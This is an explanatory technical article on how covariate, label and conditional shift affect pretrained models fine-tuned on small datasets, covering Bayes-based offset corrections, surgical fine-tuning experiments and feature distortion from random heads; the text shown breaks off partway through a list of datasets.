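# How label shift, covariate shift and conditional shift affect pretrained models fine-tuned on small datasets

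## What are the three kinds of shift, and what does fine-tuning do?

Fine-tuning means taking a machine-learning model already trained on a large dataset and training it further on a small set of examples from a new task. A clinic with 200 labelled X-rays, for instance, can start from a network trained on a million ordinary photographs. The X-rays will not follow the same statistical pattern as the photographs. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, or dataset shift, and its effect on the fine-tuned model depends on whether the change is in the inputs, the proportions of the outcomes, or the relation between inputs and outcomes.

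Some notation makes the difference exact. Let X stand for the input (an image, an email, a test result) and Y for the outcome that the model should predict (cat or truck, spam or not, sick or healthy). The source is the data the model first learned from, and the target is the data of the task to which someone adapts it. Each has a joint distribution P(X,Y), the probability of every pairing of an input with an outcome, and there are two ways to split it into factors:

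P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The bar means "given". P(Y|X) is the probability of each outcome for a given input, which a classifier tries to estimate. P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. Amos Storkey uses the example of predicting lung cancer from a person's recent smoking habits in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues' *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but a person whose habits stay the same has the same risk as before.

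Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, the share of spam in a mailbox might rise from a fifth to a half, while the kinds of messages found within spam and within legitimate mail stay the same.

Under conditional shift, P(Y|X) changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a soft drink that people call by different names in different parts of the United States. In the chapter's extreme example, all cats become "dogs" and all dogs become "cats" while the pictures stay the same, so no number of unlabelled pictures could reveal the change.

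### One change, seen from several sides

These definitions overlap, because the two factorisations describe the same data and a change in one usually shows up in the other. For example, suppose a medical test comes out positive for 90% of sick people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy people (its specificity). Half the patients at one clinic have the disease, and a tenth of those at another do. Out of 1,000 patients at the second clinic, 90 of the 100 sick patients test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. A patient who tests positive there has a 50% chance of being sick, compared with 90% at the first clinic.

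| | Half of patients sick | A tenth of patients sick |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results among the sick | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Positive results among the healthy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positive results among all patients | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Probability of disease after a positive result | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Probability of disease after a negative result | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The top two rows give P(X|Y), which is unchanged, so this is a pure label shift. P(X) has changed because positive results have become rarer, and P(Y|X) has changed too. The test works exactly as before, but anyone who looked only at the probability of disease after a positive result would conclude that the relation between test and disease no longer held.

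Conditional shift therefore means a change in P(Y|X) beyond what new outcome proportions alone would cause. The fall from 0.9 to 0.5 does not count, because a simple correction for the new proportions accounts for all of it. If the probability of disease after a positive result in the second clinic were only 0.3, the change in prevalence alone could not explain it. That would be a conditional shift, caused for example by a second infection that also triggers the test and lowers its specificity to about 77%.

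### Why the names cause trouble

Storkey credits the term "covariate shift" to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. The 2009 book, which grew out of a 2006 workshop at a machine-learning conference, introduced the term "dataset shift". Label shift is also called "prior probability shift" or "target shift" (Tasche, 2026, *Factorizable joint shift revisited*).

Using one term for different things is a bigger problem than having synonyms, which do little harm. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) collected the existing definitions and found that they contradicted one another. Several authors took covariate shift to require a fixed P(Y|X), while one paper, co-written by a member of the same team, defined it as a change in P(Y|X).

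Recent papers still define label shift differently. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines it as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed. But P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over the inputs, so if P(Y|X) is fixed, P(Y) can change only if P(X) changes. That definition therefore describes a covariate shift. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, uses the usual definition, in which P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) is fixed.

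The term "conditional shift" is especially ambiguous because it can refer to a change in either P(X|Y) or P(Y|X). *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses it for a change in P(X|Y) while P(Y) stays fixed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for a change in P(X|Y), and reserves "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X). Other writers use both terms for a change in P(Y|X). From here on, "conditional shift" means a change in P(Y|X), and "class-conditional shift" means a change in P(X|Y), the way each class looks.

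The choice of name matters because a class-conditional shift, a change in P(X|Y), can happen without a change in P(Y|X). Dive into Deep Learning describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to label cartoons. P(X|Y) has changed because cats look different in cartoons, but P(Y|X) has not, because a cartoon cat is still a cat. This is a conditional shift if that term means a change in P(X|Y), but a covariate shift if the term means a change in P(Y|X).

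Real cases can be harder to classify. The same chapter describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. It had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. The textbook calls the result extreme covariate shift. But nearly all the older men in those data were sick, whereas many of the older men tested in practice would be healthy. The probability of disease given a blood profile typical of older men would therefore change too, which makes the case at least partly a conditional shift.

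"Outcome distribution" is ambiguous, like "conditional shift". It can mean P(Y), how common each outcome is overall, or P(Y|X), how likely each outcome is for a given input. In the clinics, P(Y) for disease drops from 0.5 to 0.1, while P(Y|X) for disease among patients with a positive result drops from 0.9 to 0.5. The common claim that a change in outcomes does more harm than a change in inputs is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which of the two is meant.

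### Arguing from causes

Researchers can seldom tell from a small target sample which factor has stayed fixed, so they usually reason from the direction of causation. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes causal prediction, where the input causes the outcome, from anticausal prediction, where the outcome causes the input. Using a gene's DNA sequence to predict how a cell will splice it is causal. Recognizing a handwritten 7 is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

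Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the mechanism turning cause into effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), which stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes. This is covariate shift. If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y), which stays the same when the outcome proportions change. This is label shift. P(Y|X) then depends on both the mechanism and the proportions, so it changes when the proportions do, as it did in the clinics. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry with an effect that equals its cause plus uniform noise. The expected effect is a straight line in the cause, but the expected cause given the effect is a bent curve whose shape depends heavily on how the causes are distributed.

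The standard anticausal example comes from medicine, where diseases cause symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the example of infection, where prevention makes infections rarer but does not change the clinical picture of an infected patient. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give credit-card fraud as a causal example, reasoning that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. Their definitions allow covariate shift only where X causes Y and label shift only where Y causes X.

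That goes further than the evidence. Schölkopf and colleagues prove no theorems, and their empirical support is a reanalysis of three earlier studies on a related question, whether extra unlabelled inputs improve a classifier. In theory, these inputs should help in anticausal problems but not in causal ones. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar results for language tasks and restates the rule that conditionals should stay invariant only in the causal direction. This work supports the underlying assumption but doesn't show how often a disease looks the same in two hospitals with different scanners.

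The direction makes no difference when every image has exactly one correct label. P(Y|X) is then 0 or 1 everywhere, and a change in label proportions can't change it. As Dive into Deep Learning points out, a label shift then also satisfies the definition of covariate shift. P(Y|X) differed between the clinics because a test result leaves the diagnosis uncertain. In much of image recognition, the label is close to certain given the image, so the same change can be both a label shift and a covariate shift.

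### What fine-tuning changes

Most of this theory was developed for a different problem from fine-tuning. In the setting Tasche studies, the analyst has inputs from the target but no outcomes, and has to use assumptions to correct a model that is already trained. Moreno-Torres and colleagues called shifts in which both factors change impossible to solve. Fine-tuning makes the problem easier because it provides labelled target examples. Even if there are only thirty, each is direct evidence about P(Y|X).

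Pretraining is the first, large training run. It may use data labeled by humans, such as ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It may instead be self-supervised, meaning the model learns to predict one part of each input from the rest, such as the next word of a text. In both cases, all the network's layers but the last turn an input x into a list of numbers, the features φ(x), which form its representation. The last layer, the head, computes a score w_k · φ(x) + b_k for each class k, where w_k and b_k are learned weights. A standard function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

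To adapt the network to new outcomes, a practitioner replaces the old head with a new one. Linear probing trains only this new head and leaves the representation frozen. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, describes linear probing as a diagnostic for how good the representation is before any adaptation. Frozen features cannot adjust to a new domain. In the review's experiments, linear probing used the least compute but performed worst, with an area under the ROC curve (a score on which random guessing scores 50%) of 59.5%.

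Linear probing and full fine-tuning cannot show whether pretraining helped without a from-scratch control, which is the same network trained on the same target data from random weights. Researchers call it negative transfer when the pretrained model performs worse than this control. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of models for the electrical activity of muscles, includes linear probing, full fine-tuning and a from-scratch control on 19 datasets. Comparing linear probing with full fine-tuning tests whether the frozen features already contain the useful information, and comparing full fine-tuning with the control isolates what the pretrained weights add beyond the network's design.

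*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook written largely by an AI model from course notes, gives a small example of pretraining and fine-tuning. A small network first learned to tell airplanes from automobiles on 600 photographs. The target task was to tell cats from trucks, with 15 training images of each. Over eight random seeds, a control network trained from scratch averaged 63.6% accuracy on test images, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a new head on frozen features reached 69.5%, and full fine-tuning reached 76.7%.

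Pretraining on 600 pictures with no cats or trucks raised accuracy by 13 percentage points, and more than half of that gain came only when the features could change. The control's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, against 1.0 for frozen features and 1.2 for fine-tuning, so in a single run the control could easily have matched the frozen features by chance. Birchfield used updates about 30 times smaller for the pretrained layers than for the head, reasoning that large updates from 30 images would wreck what those layers had learned. The book leaves testing this explanation as an exercise.

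Birchfield then replaced the small network with ResNet-18, a standard image model pretrained on ImageNet. It has about 11.7 million weights and outputs 512 features, so a two-class head needs at most 1,026 weights. Training only this head on the same 30 images gave 98.1%. Birchfield acknowledges that richer pretraining only partly explains this result, because ImageNet already contains cats and several kinds of vehicle.

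### Where label shift has no meaning

Under label shift, the same classes occur in different proportions in the source and target, and each class is assumed to look the same in both. Moving from airplanes and automobiles to cats and trucks is not label shift, because the source has no cats and so no P(X|cat) to hold fixed. For its correction method, Dive into Deep Learning therefore requires the target to contain only categories already present in the source. Tasche needs a general form of the same condition, that whatever has probability zero in the source also has probability zero in the target, and calls it "a rather strong assumption".

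Self-supervised pretraining usually doesn't meet the condition. A network that learned to fill in missing patches of photographs has no diagnoses among its outcomes, so a change in the proportion of pneumonia since pretraining is undefined. Covariate shift and conditional shift are somewhat easier to apply, because one can ask whether the same image would have received the same diagnosis if a doctor had labelled the pretraining images. Language models are a partial exception. A model that answers with a word such as "positive" keeps its pretraining vocabulary as its set of outcomes, and the frequency of that word can change.

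### Two gaps

A fine-tuned model has to handle two gaps, and studies of "shift" may concern either. The pretraining gap is the difference between the source data and the target task, while the deployment gap is the difference between the small fine-tuning sample and the cases the model will be used on.

Part of the deployment gap comes from chance in sampling. At a prevalence of 10%, a sample of 30 patients contains three sick people on average, and there is a 4% chance that it contains none. Another part comes from how the sample is designed. Birchfield's sample held equal numbers of cats and trucks, as is often done for convenience, and a model tuned on balanced classes faces a label shift when it is deployed where the classes are not balanced. Storkey lists this practice as a form of dataset shift that people introduce on purpose. The rest comes from real differences between the sample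 and the deployment population, such as when the sample comes from one hospital and the patients from another.

A method that does better on test data matching the fine-tuning sample can do worse in deployment, so testing only on matched data can lead to choosing the wrong method. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compares full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten datasets where the deployment data differs from the fine-tuning data. Full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on test data that matched the fine-tuning sample, but 7% less accurate on test data that did not.

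### Putting a number on a shift

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Total variation is the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any single event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the target from the source is the average, over target data, of the log of the ratio of an observation's probability under the target to its probability under the source.

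With the first clinic as source and the second as target, the total variation between their proportions of sick and healthy patients is 0.4, and the KL divergence is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). KL divergence is not symmetric, so it rises to 0.51 if source and target are swapped. For the same label shift, the total variation is 0.32 when measured on test results instead of diagnoses. A divergence therefore means little unless one knows which distribution it compares and in which direction. When source and target share no classes, the total variation on the outcomes is 1, its maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite. Pretraining on airplanes and automobiles still helped with cats and trucks, even though the two pairs share no classes.

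## Which part of a pretrained network does each shift make wrong?

A divergence measures the size of a shift but does not show which part of the network the shift makes wrong. A pretrained network consists of a representation φ(x), which turns an input into features, and a head, which turns the features into scores. Either or both might need repair. If only the head is wrong, a practitioner can keep the features and refit a small number of weights. If the features are wrong, a new head cannot recover the information they leave out, and the practitioner has to correct a much larger part of the network using the small target sample.

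### Label shift changes only the offsets in the head

Let p stand for probabilities in the source and q for probabilities in the target. By Bayes' rule, the probability of outcome y for input x in the target is

q(y|x) = q(x|y) q(y) / q(x)

Under label shift each class looks the same in both datasets, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Bayes' rule applied to the source gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y), and substituting this in gives

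q(y|x) = p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y) × p(x)/q(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so it drops out once the probabilities have to add up to 1:

q(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) q(y)/p(y)

In a network, the probability of class k is proportional to the exponential of its score, or logit, z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k. Multiplying the probability by q(k)/p(k) is therefore the same as adding log q(k)/p(k) to the logit, which can be done by changing the offset b_k and leaving the features φ and the weights w_k as they are. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Menon and colleagues with showing that this adjustment gives the best possible classifier under label shift.

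With K classes, the correction has K − 1 free numbers, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the predicted probabilities. A two-class head on ResNet-18 has 1,026 parameters, but a label shift requires changing only one. At the first clinic, the odds of disease after a positive result were 9 to 1. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the sick and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the healthy, so the correction divides the odds by 9. The odds at the second clinic are therefore even, which matches the 50% found by counting patients.

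The features can stay because, by the formula, q(y|x) depends on x only through the source probabilities p(y|x), so if φ(x) holds everything about x that matters for p(y|x), it also holds everything that matters for q(y|x). With two classes, the correction moves every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) derives a test from this. Pure label shift leaves the area under the ROC curve unchanged, so if the area differs between source and target by more than chance allows, something else has shifted too.

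### Conditions for the correction

The correction works only if every target class was present in the source. If p(k) = 0, the ratio is infinite and the old head has no weights w_k to correct. The correction is therefore more relevant to the deployment gap than to the pretraining gap.

The model must also have learned p(y|x) well. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error in the log-odds stays the same size on the target, although the error in the probability can grow or shrink. Suppose a model at the first clinic gives 95% after a positive result, when the right figure is 90%. After the correction, it gives 68% at the second clinic, where the right figure is 50%, so the error grows from 5 percentage points to 18.

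Correcting for label shift requires only the ratio of target to training class proportions, q(y)/p(y), as *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) notes. But a small target sample gives a rough estimate of q(y), and p(y) is less certain than it looks. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class frequencies in the training data may differ from the proportions the trained network has effectively learned, and estimates the learned proportions from the network's predictions. For large models pretrained on web data, the training frequencies may be unknown, so *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (2023) estimates them from a few examples of the new task.

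Finally, P(X|Y) has to stay fixed. If the sick patients at the second clinic also have milder symptoms, new offsets will not be enough.

### When the inputs change

Covariate shift leaves the correct rule P(Y|X) unchanged, so a network that had learned this rule for every possible input would need no repair. A real network has learned it only where the source had data. Elsewhere, its features may merge inputs that the target task needs to keep apart, in which case the features have to change. If the features do keep those inputs apart, the head may still fit the target data poorly because it was fitted as a compromise over the source data, and refitting it is then enough. We can't tell which part is wrong just from knowing that the shift is a covariate shift.

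A class-conditional shift also gives the old head feature values it was never fitted to. A noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but its features differ from those of the clean photograph. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proves that a new first layer can always undo a simple shift of this kind in a two-layer network. In that case, the target inputs are the source inputs multiplied by an invertible matrix A, and the labels stay the same. The new layer can multiply its input by the inverse of A, then do what the old first layer did.

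A new head may be unable to correct for a shift in the inputs. In one counterexample, the shift A reverses the sign of every input. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, u), where u is the unit's weighted input. Because u was positive for all the source data, it is now always negative, so every feature is zero for every image and no head can tell the images apart.

Real networks lose information less abruptly. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) trained linear heads on the frozen outputs of different layers of vision transformers, image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. Heads on the final layers performed worse as the shift from the pretraining data grew, while heads on intermediate layers declined less. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports the same pattern for a transformer with 86 million weights on images of flowers,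 ordinary small photographs, and photographs with altered contrast or speckle noise. After full fine-tuning, accuracy instead rose steadily towards the final layers.

In these models, the middle layers often retain useful information that the late layers lose. Neither study measured the shift directly. The second used accuracy after fine-tuning as a rough substitute, which ranged from 99.2% on flowers to 89.6% on speckle noise, but accuracy can also be low because a dataset is hard.

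### When the rule changes

Under conditional shift, the old head is wrong even if the features are perfect. Lee and colleagues cover the easiest case, in which every target output is the source output multiplied by a constant t. Multiplying the head by t corrects the error, but changing only the first layer may not. For example, if t = −1 and the head's weights are all positive, features that cannot go below zero cannot produce the negative outputs that the target requires.

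In harder cases, the new rule depends on information that the features omit. In the clinic example, a doctor would want to tell the disease from the second infection that triggers the test, but if a network was trained where only the disease occurred, its training did not reward features that separate the two. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) gives evidence that networks discard such information by the last layer. It studies images where an irrelevant attribute, such as the background, predicts the label in the source but not in the target. A classifier trained on selected features from all layers was significantly more accurate than one that used only last-layer features, as measured on the group of images where each did worst.

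### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues then tested on real images whether the kind of shift determines which part of a network to update. They took ResNets already trained on a source dataset, including the head, and used surgical fine-tuning, their term for updating one block of layers at a time on a small labelled target sample while freezing the rest. The networks had three or four convolutional blocks followed by a last layer. Target samples included 400 images for Waterbirds, 1,000 for CIFAR-C and 5,000 for ImageNet-C, and the test images came from the same distribution as the target sample.

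They sorted seven scenarios into three groups:

- Input-level shifts add severe corruption, such as noise, blur or snow, to the photographs in two standard datasets (CIFAR-C and ImageNet-C).
- Feature-level shifts keep the classes but replace the kinds of things within them, so that "vegetables" contains different vegetables (Living-17 and Entity-30).
- Output-level shifts change how features relate to labels. CIFAR-Flip renumbers ten classes so that 0 becomes 9, 1 becomes 8 and so on. In the Waterbirds source data, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, while the target has equal numbers of all four combinations. CelebA does the same with blond hair and gender.

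| Scenario | Best part to tune | No adaptation | Full fine-tuning | Best part only | Gain over full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-C | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 | 0.9 |
| Living-17 | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 0.4 |
| Entity-30 | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Last layer | 0.0 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 7.9 |
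| Waterbirds | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 | 1.9 |
| CelebA | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 | 4.0 |

The figures are percentages of target images classified correctly, averaged over three runs. The best part to fine-tune followed the expected order in all seven scenarios, but most gains were modest. On CIFAR-C, full fine-tuning raised accuracy by 27 points over the unadapted network, and fine-tuning only the best block added 3 more. The gain on Living-17 was smaller than the standard error. Finding the best part took a separate training run for each block and extra labelled target images to compare them. On CIFAR-C, the first block was a good choice even with one image per class, and its advantage shrank as the sample grew.

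In a more controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues damaged a network by adding noise to the weights of one block, then tuned each block in turn. When the first block was damaged, tuning it restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning and 33.7% for tuning only the last layer. When the last layer was damaged, tuning the third block worked as well as tuning the last layer (92.0% and 91.8%). Tuning a neighbouring block can sometimes compensate for the damage, so the best block to tune is not always the damaged one.

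Their main theorem shows how full fine-tuning can do worse than tuning only the first layer. The network has no max(0, u) step and computes f(x) = v · Bx, where B computes the features and v is the head. Half the target inputs resemble the source inputs and half lie in new directions. The correct rule is the same for all of them, so this is a covariate shift. First-layer tuning reaches zero error with high probability once the number of target examples is large enough relative to the number of new directions. Full fine-tuning never reaches zero error if the network has a single feature and there are fewer target examples than source directions.

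This happens because, in such a network, v² minus the squared length of B stays constant during training, so B cannot grow to fit the new directions unless v changes too. Some source directions appear in none of the target examples. The features in those directions don't change, so they stop being correct when v changes. Freezing v prevents this. The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

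### Which shifts did the seven scenarios test?

Lee and colleagues' three groups of shifts do not match covariate, label and conditional shift one to one. Corrupting images changes how each class looks, so it is a class-conditional shift. It is also a covariate shift if the same noisy picture would have had the same label in the source. Replacing black bears with polar bears under the label "bear" fits both descriptions equally well. Yet changing the first block worked best for corruption, while changing a middle block worked best for new subclasses. The formal type of a shift therefore does not determine by itself which layers to change, because the kind of visual difference also matters.

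CIFAR-Flip is a pure conditional shift because every label changes while the images stay the same and the class proportions stay equal. It is not a label shift in the usual sense, although Lee and colleagues call it one, and adding offsets to the logits would not fix it.

The shifts in Waterbirds and CelebA are harder to classify. A clear picture of a waterbird shows a waterbird on any background, so P(Y|X) for the whole image has not changed, but the probability of a waterbird given the background has. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, class CelebA as concept shift, their name for a change in P(Y|X). One could also treat the four combinations of bird and background as four classes, in which case only their proportions differ. This would explain why the last layer was enough, since features that separate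 the four classes remain sufficient when their proportions change.

None of the seven scenarios is a pure label shift between the classes the network predicts, so these experiments do not test the claim that label shift affects only the head's offsets. That claim rests on the derivation and its conditions.

### Does the pattern hold in later models?

Lee and colleagues' results with transformers are mixed. On Living-17, tuning one middle block of a vision transformer reached 86.1%, against 77.3% for full fine-tuning. On tissue images from a new hospital, with 100 labelled examples, tuning the earliest layer worked best (95.6% against 92.3%), which fits a difference in lighting and staining. But these gaps depended on the training method. With AdamW, an optimizer that suits transformers better, the gap on the tissue images fell to half a percentage point. On satellite images with AdamW, full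 fine-tuning of a mid-sized transformer did worse than the unadapted model, but full fine-tuning of a larger transformer slightly beat every partial method.

*GeneralizeFormer* (2025), which generates adapted weights for a network at test time instead of fine-tuning it, gives some support to the original ordering. The generated weights differed from the originals mostly in the low layers for input-level shifts, in the middle layers for feature-level shifts and in the high layers for output-level shifts.

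In the most extensive recent test, *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five robot models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They fine-tuned each region of each model separately and measured how much its weights changed relative to their size. The weights changed most in the vision encoder when appearance changed, in the language part when instructions were reworded, and in both the vision encoder and the action head, which outputs the movements, when objects were new. For each type of shift, the same regions changed most in all five models. All these shifts are changes in the inputs, but they affected different regions, including the action head when a new object had to be gripped differently.

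Knowing which part of the network a shift had made wrong was useful when one thing had changed. On a physical robot with reworded instructions and 20 examples, a method that put its few trainable weights mainly where a diagnostic test found they were needed succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts. Full fine-tuning succeeded in 22, and spreading a similar number of trainable weights evenly over the network succeeded in 7.

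Tuning only the dominant region worked poorly when appearance, layout, objects and instructions changed together. In the largest model, it reached 56% success in simulation, compared with 62% for tuning the same number of weights spread evenly and 75% for full fine-tuning. The ranking was the same in all five models. Tuning a single region is therefore a poor choice when a deployment combines several changes. Dividing the weights among regions in proportion to their measured need came close to full fine-tuning.

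A large change near a network's output is weak evidence that the shift itself concerned the outputs. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) tracked 15 language models over 240 fine-tuning runs. In 189 of the 190 runs with standard training, features changed more in layers closer to the output. These layers tend to receive larger updates, so Billa repeated some runs with the relative update size held equal across layers. The pattern then persisted in only some of the models.

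Retraining only the head may not be enough. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) studied airfoils and found that retuning only the head and the normalization layers did no better than training from scratch, though small modules added to the frozen features recovered most of the benefit of pretraining.

### How a random head spoils good features

Lee and colleagues started with a head that already worked. In most fine-tuning the outcomes are new, so the head starts from random weights or zeros, and fine-tuning from that start can damage features that did not need to change. Kumar and colleagues call this damage feature distortion in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*.

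In the linear network f(x) = v · Bx, B maps the input to features and v is the head. For one training example, the update to B is proportional to (y − v · Bx) v xᵀ, which is the prediction error times the head times the input. A poor head makes the error large, so the features change a lot, but only in directions that the training inputs cover. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

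Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained network has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which already equals the correct output. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0 and should become 1. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0. Full fine-tuning raises v and b₁ together, in small steps, until their product is 1. Because v² − b₁² stays at −1, training stops at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27, while b₂ is still 1. The model is then correct whenever x₂ = 0, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

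Linear probing avoids this. With the feature frozen, v goes to 1 and the model is right everywhere. Full fine-tuning after that changes nothing, because the error is already zero. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect features, full fine-tuning from a random head has some error outside the training directions at every moment of training, while fine-tuning from a probed head has none. For imperfect features, they could prove only that the random start does harm, with a lower bound on the error that grows as the initial head gets further from the ideal one.

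Across the ten datasets, linear probing followed by full fine-tuning averaged 68.9% accuracy on deployment data, compared with 66.2% for linear probing alone and 59.3% for full fine-tuning alone. It also did best on data that matched the fine-tuning sample, at 85.7%. Stopping full fine-tuning alone at the best point for the deployment data raised its accuracy there only to 61.3%. Probing first also reduced the change in the features by a factor of 10 to 100.

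The fine-tuning sets contained between 20,000 and more than a million images, so the results don't come from small datasets. Full fine-tuning also beat probing where the deployment data were nearly identical to the fine-tuning data, or where the pretrained features were weaker. The theory covers covariate shift between the fine-tuning and deployment data, with good pretrained features and the same relationship between inputs and labels in both.

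Later work supports the remedy, probing before fine-tuning, more clearly than the explanation. *Lipsum-FT* (2024) examined transformers trained on images with captions and confirmed that fine-tuning lowers accuracy on shifted data. The theory predicts that features change more on the fine-tuning data than on the shifted data, but the paper did not find this. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) extends the analysis to transformers with an approximation that treats training as nearly linear around the starting weights. It argues that probing first protects the features because it brings the predictions close to optimal and increases the size of the head's weights before fine-tuning begins.

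Chen and colleagues tested probing before fine-tuning in federated learning, where many clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data, and each then tunes it on its own data. Ordinary fine-tuning improved accuracy on a client's own data but lowered it on other clients' data, even with smaller updates or a penalty for moving away from the shared model. Across seven datasets with covariate or concept shift, probing first gave a better balance between accuracy on a client's own data and accuracy on other clients' data.

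### When the source never taught the feature

Probing before fine-tuning relies on the pretrained features being good enough to train a useful head. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a conditional shift where they are not. The input distribution stays the same, but the target output is a sum of m + 1 features, and the network learned only m of them in pretraining. Because a new head cannot supply the missing feature, training it on the old ones gives them the wrong weights, and fine-tuning from that head does not bring the test error to zero.

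They let the head adapt much faster than the features, and assume that the pretrained network has a spare hidden unit with weights close to zero. A unit's direction changes at a rate inversely proportional to the squared length of its weight vector, so the spare unit turns quickly towards the missing feature while the others barely move. The head corrects its own weights during this process. The number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions and does not depend on m. A network that starts from random weights needs more examples.

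The proof covers only two-layer networks with one missing feature, and it assumes all the features are orthogonal. Practitioners already use a milder version of the method when they give the head larger updates than the pretrained layers, as Birchfield did with the cats and trucks.

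## What happens when only the proportions of the outcomes change?

If the model stays fixed while the proportions of the outcomes change, correcting for label shift requires only new offsets in the head. But fine-tuning on a sample with the wrong proportions could also damage the features. The most informative experiments on this test the extreme case, where some classes are missing from the fine-tuning sample.

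### Classes missing from the fine-tuning sample

A small sample can easily miss a class by chance. If a class makes up 2% of the target, the probability that 100 random examples contain none of it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 30 examples the probability is 55%, and it falls below 5% only at 149 examples. If the target has ten such classes, a sample of 100 misses at least one of them 77% of the time.

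*Holistic Transfer* (Tu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies pretrained models that already recognize every class in the target, but whose users have fine-tuning data for only some of those classes. In one of its examples, researchers set up a camera trap in a new location, and a rare species may not walk past while they are collecting images. In another, a biologist fine-tunes a classifier on non-toxic plants and then takes it into the wild, where it will probably label similar-looking toxic plants as non-toxic.

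The pretraining gap here is a change in image style, for example from photographs to clip art. Tu and colleagues assume that the deployment gap is a pure label shift, in which some classes are absent from the fine-tuning data but appear at deployment. The formula for the offsets doesn't work when a class's original share is zero, but the pretrained head still has weights for the missing classes, so an offset could in principle be enough to correct for the shift.

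Fine-tuning improved accuracy on the classes in the sample and sharply reduced it on the missing ones. Tu and colleagues first tried updating only the normalization layers, which rescale the features and seem to capture much of an image's style, but this helped little. They then trained on several subsets of the sample, each leaving out some of the available classes, and averaged the resulting weight changes. Averaging was meant to cancel the changes that favour particular classes and keep the change in style, which is common to all the subsets.

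Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, a team that overlaps with Tu's, then looked for the part of the network that fine-tuning had damaged. They used three groups of datasets:

- ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S contain artistic renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs was the starting model, and the fine-tuning samples held 12,567 and 20,444 images from half the classes.
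- Eight datasets from the VTAB benchmark cover subjects such as flowers, pets and satellite images. The starting model was CLIP, which learned from captioned images on the web, and the samples again covered about half the classes.
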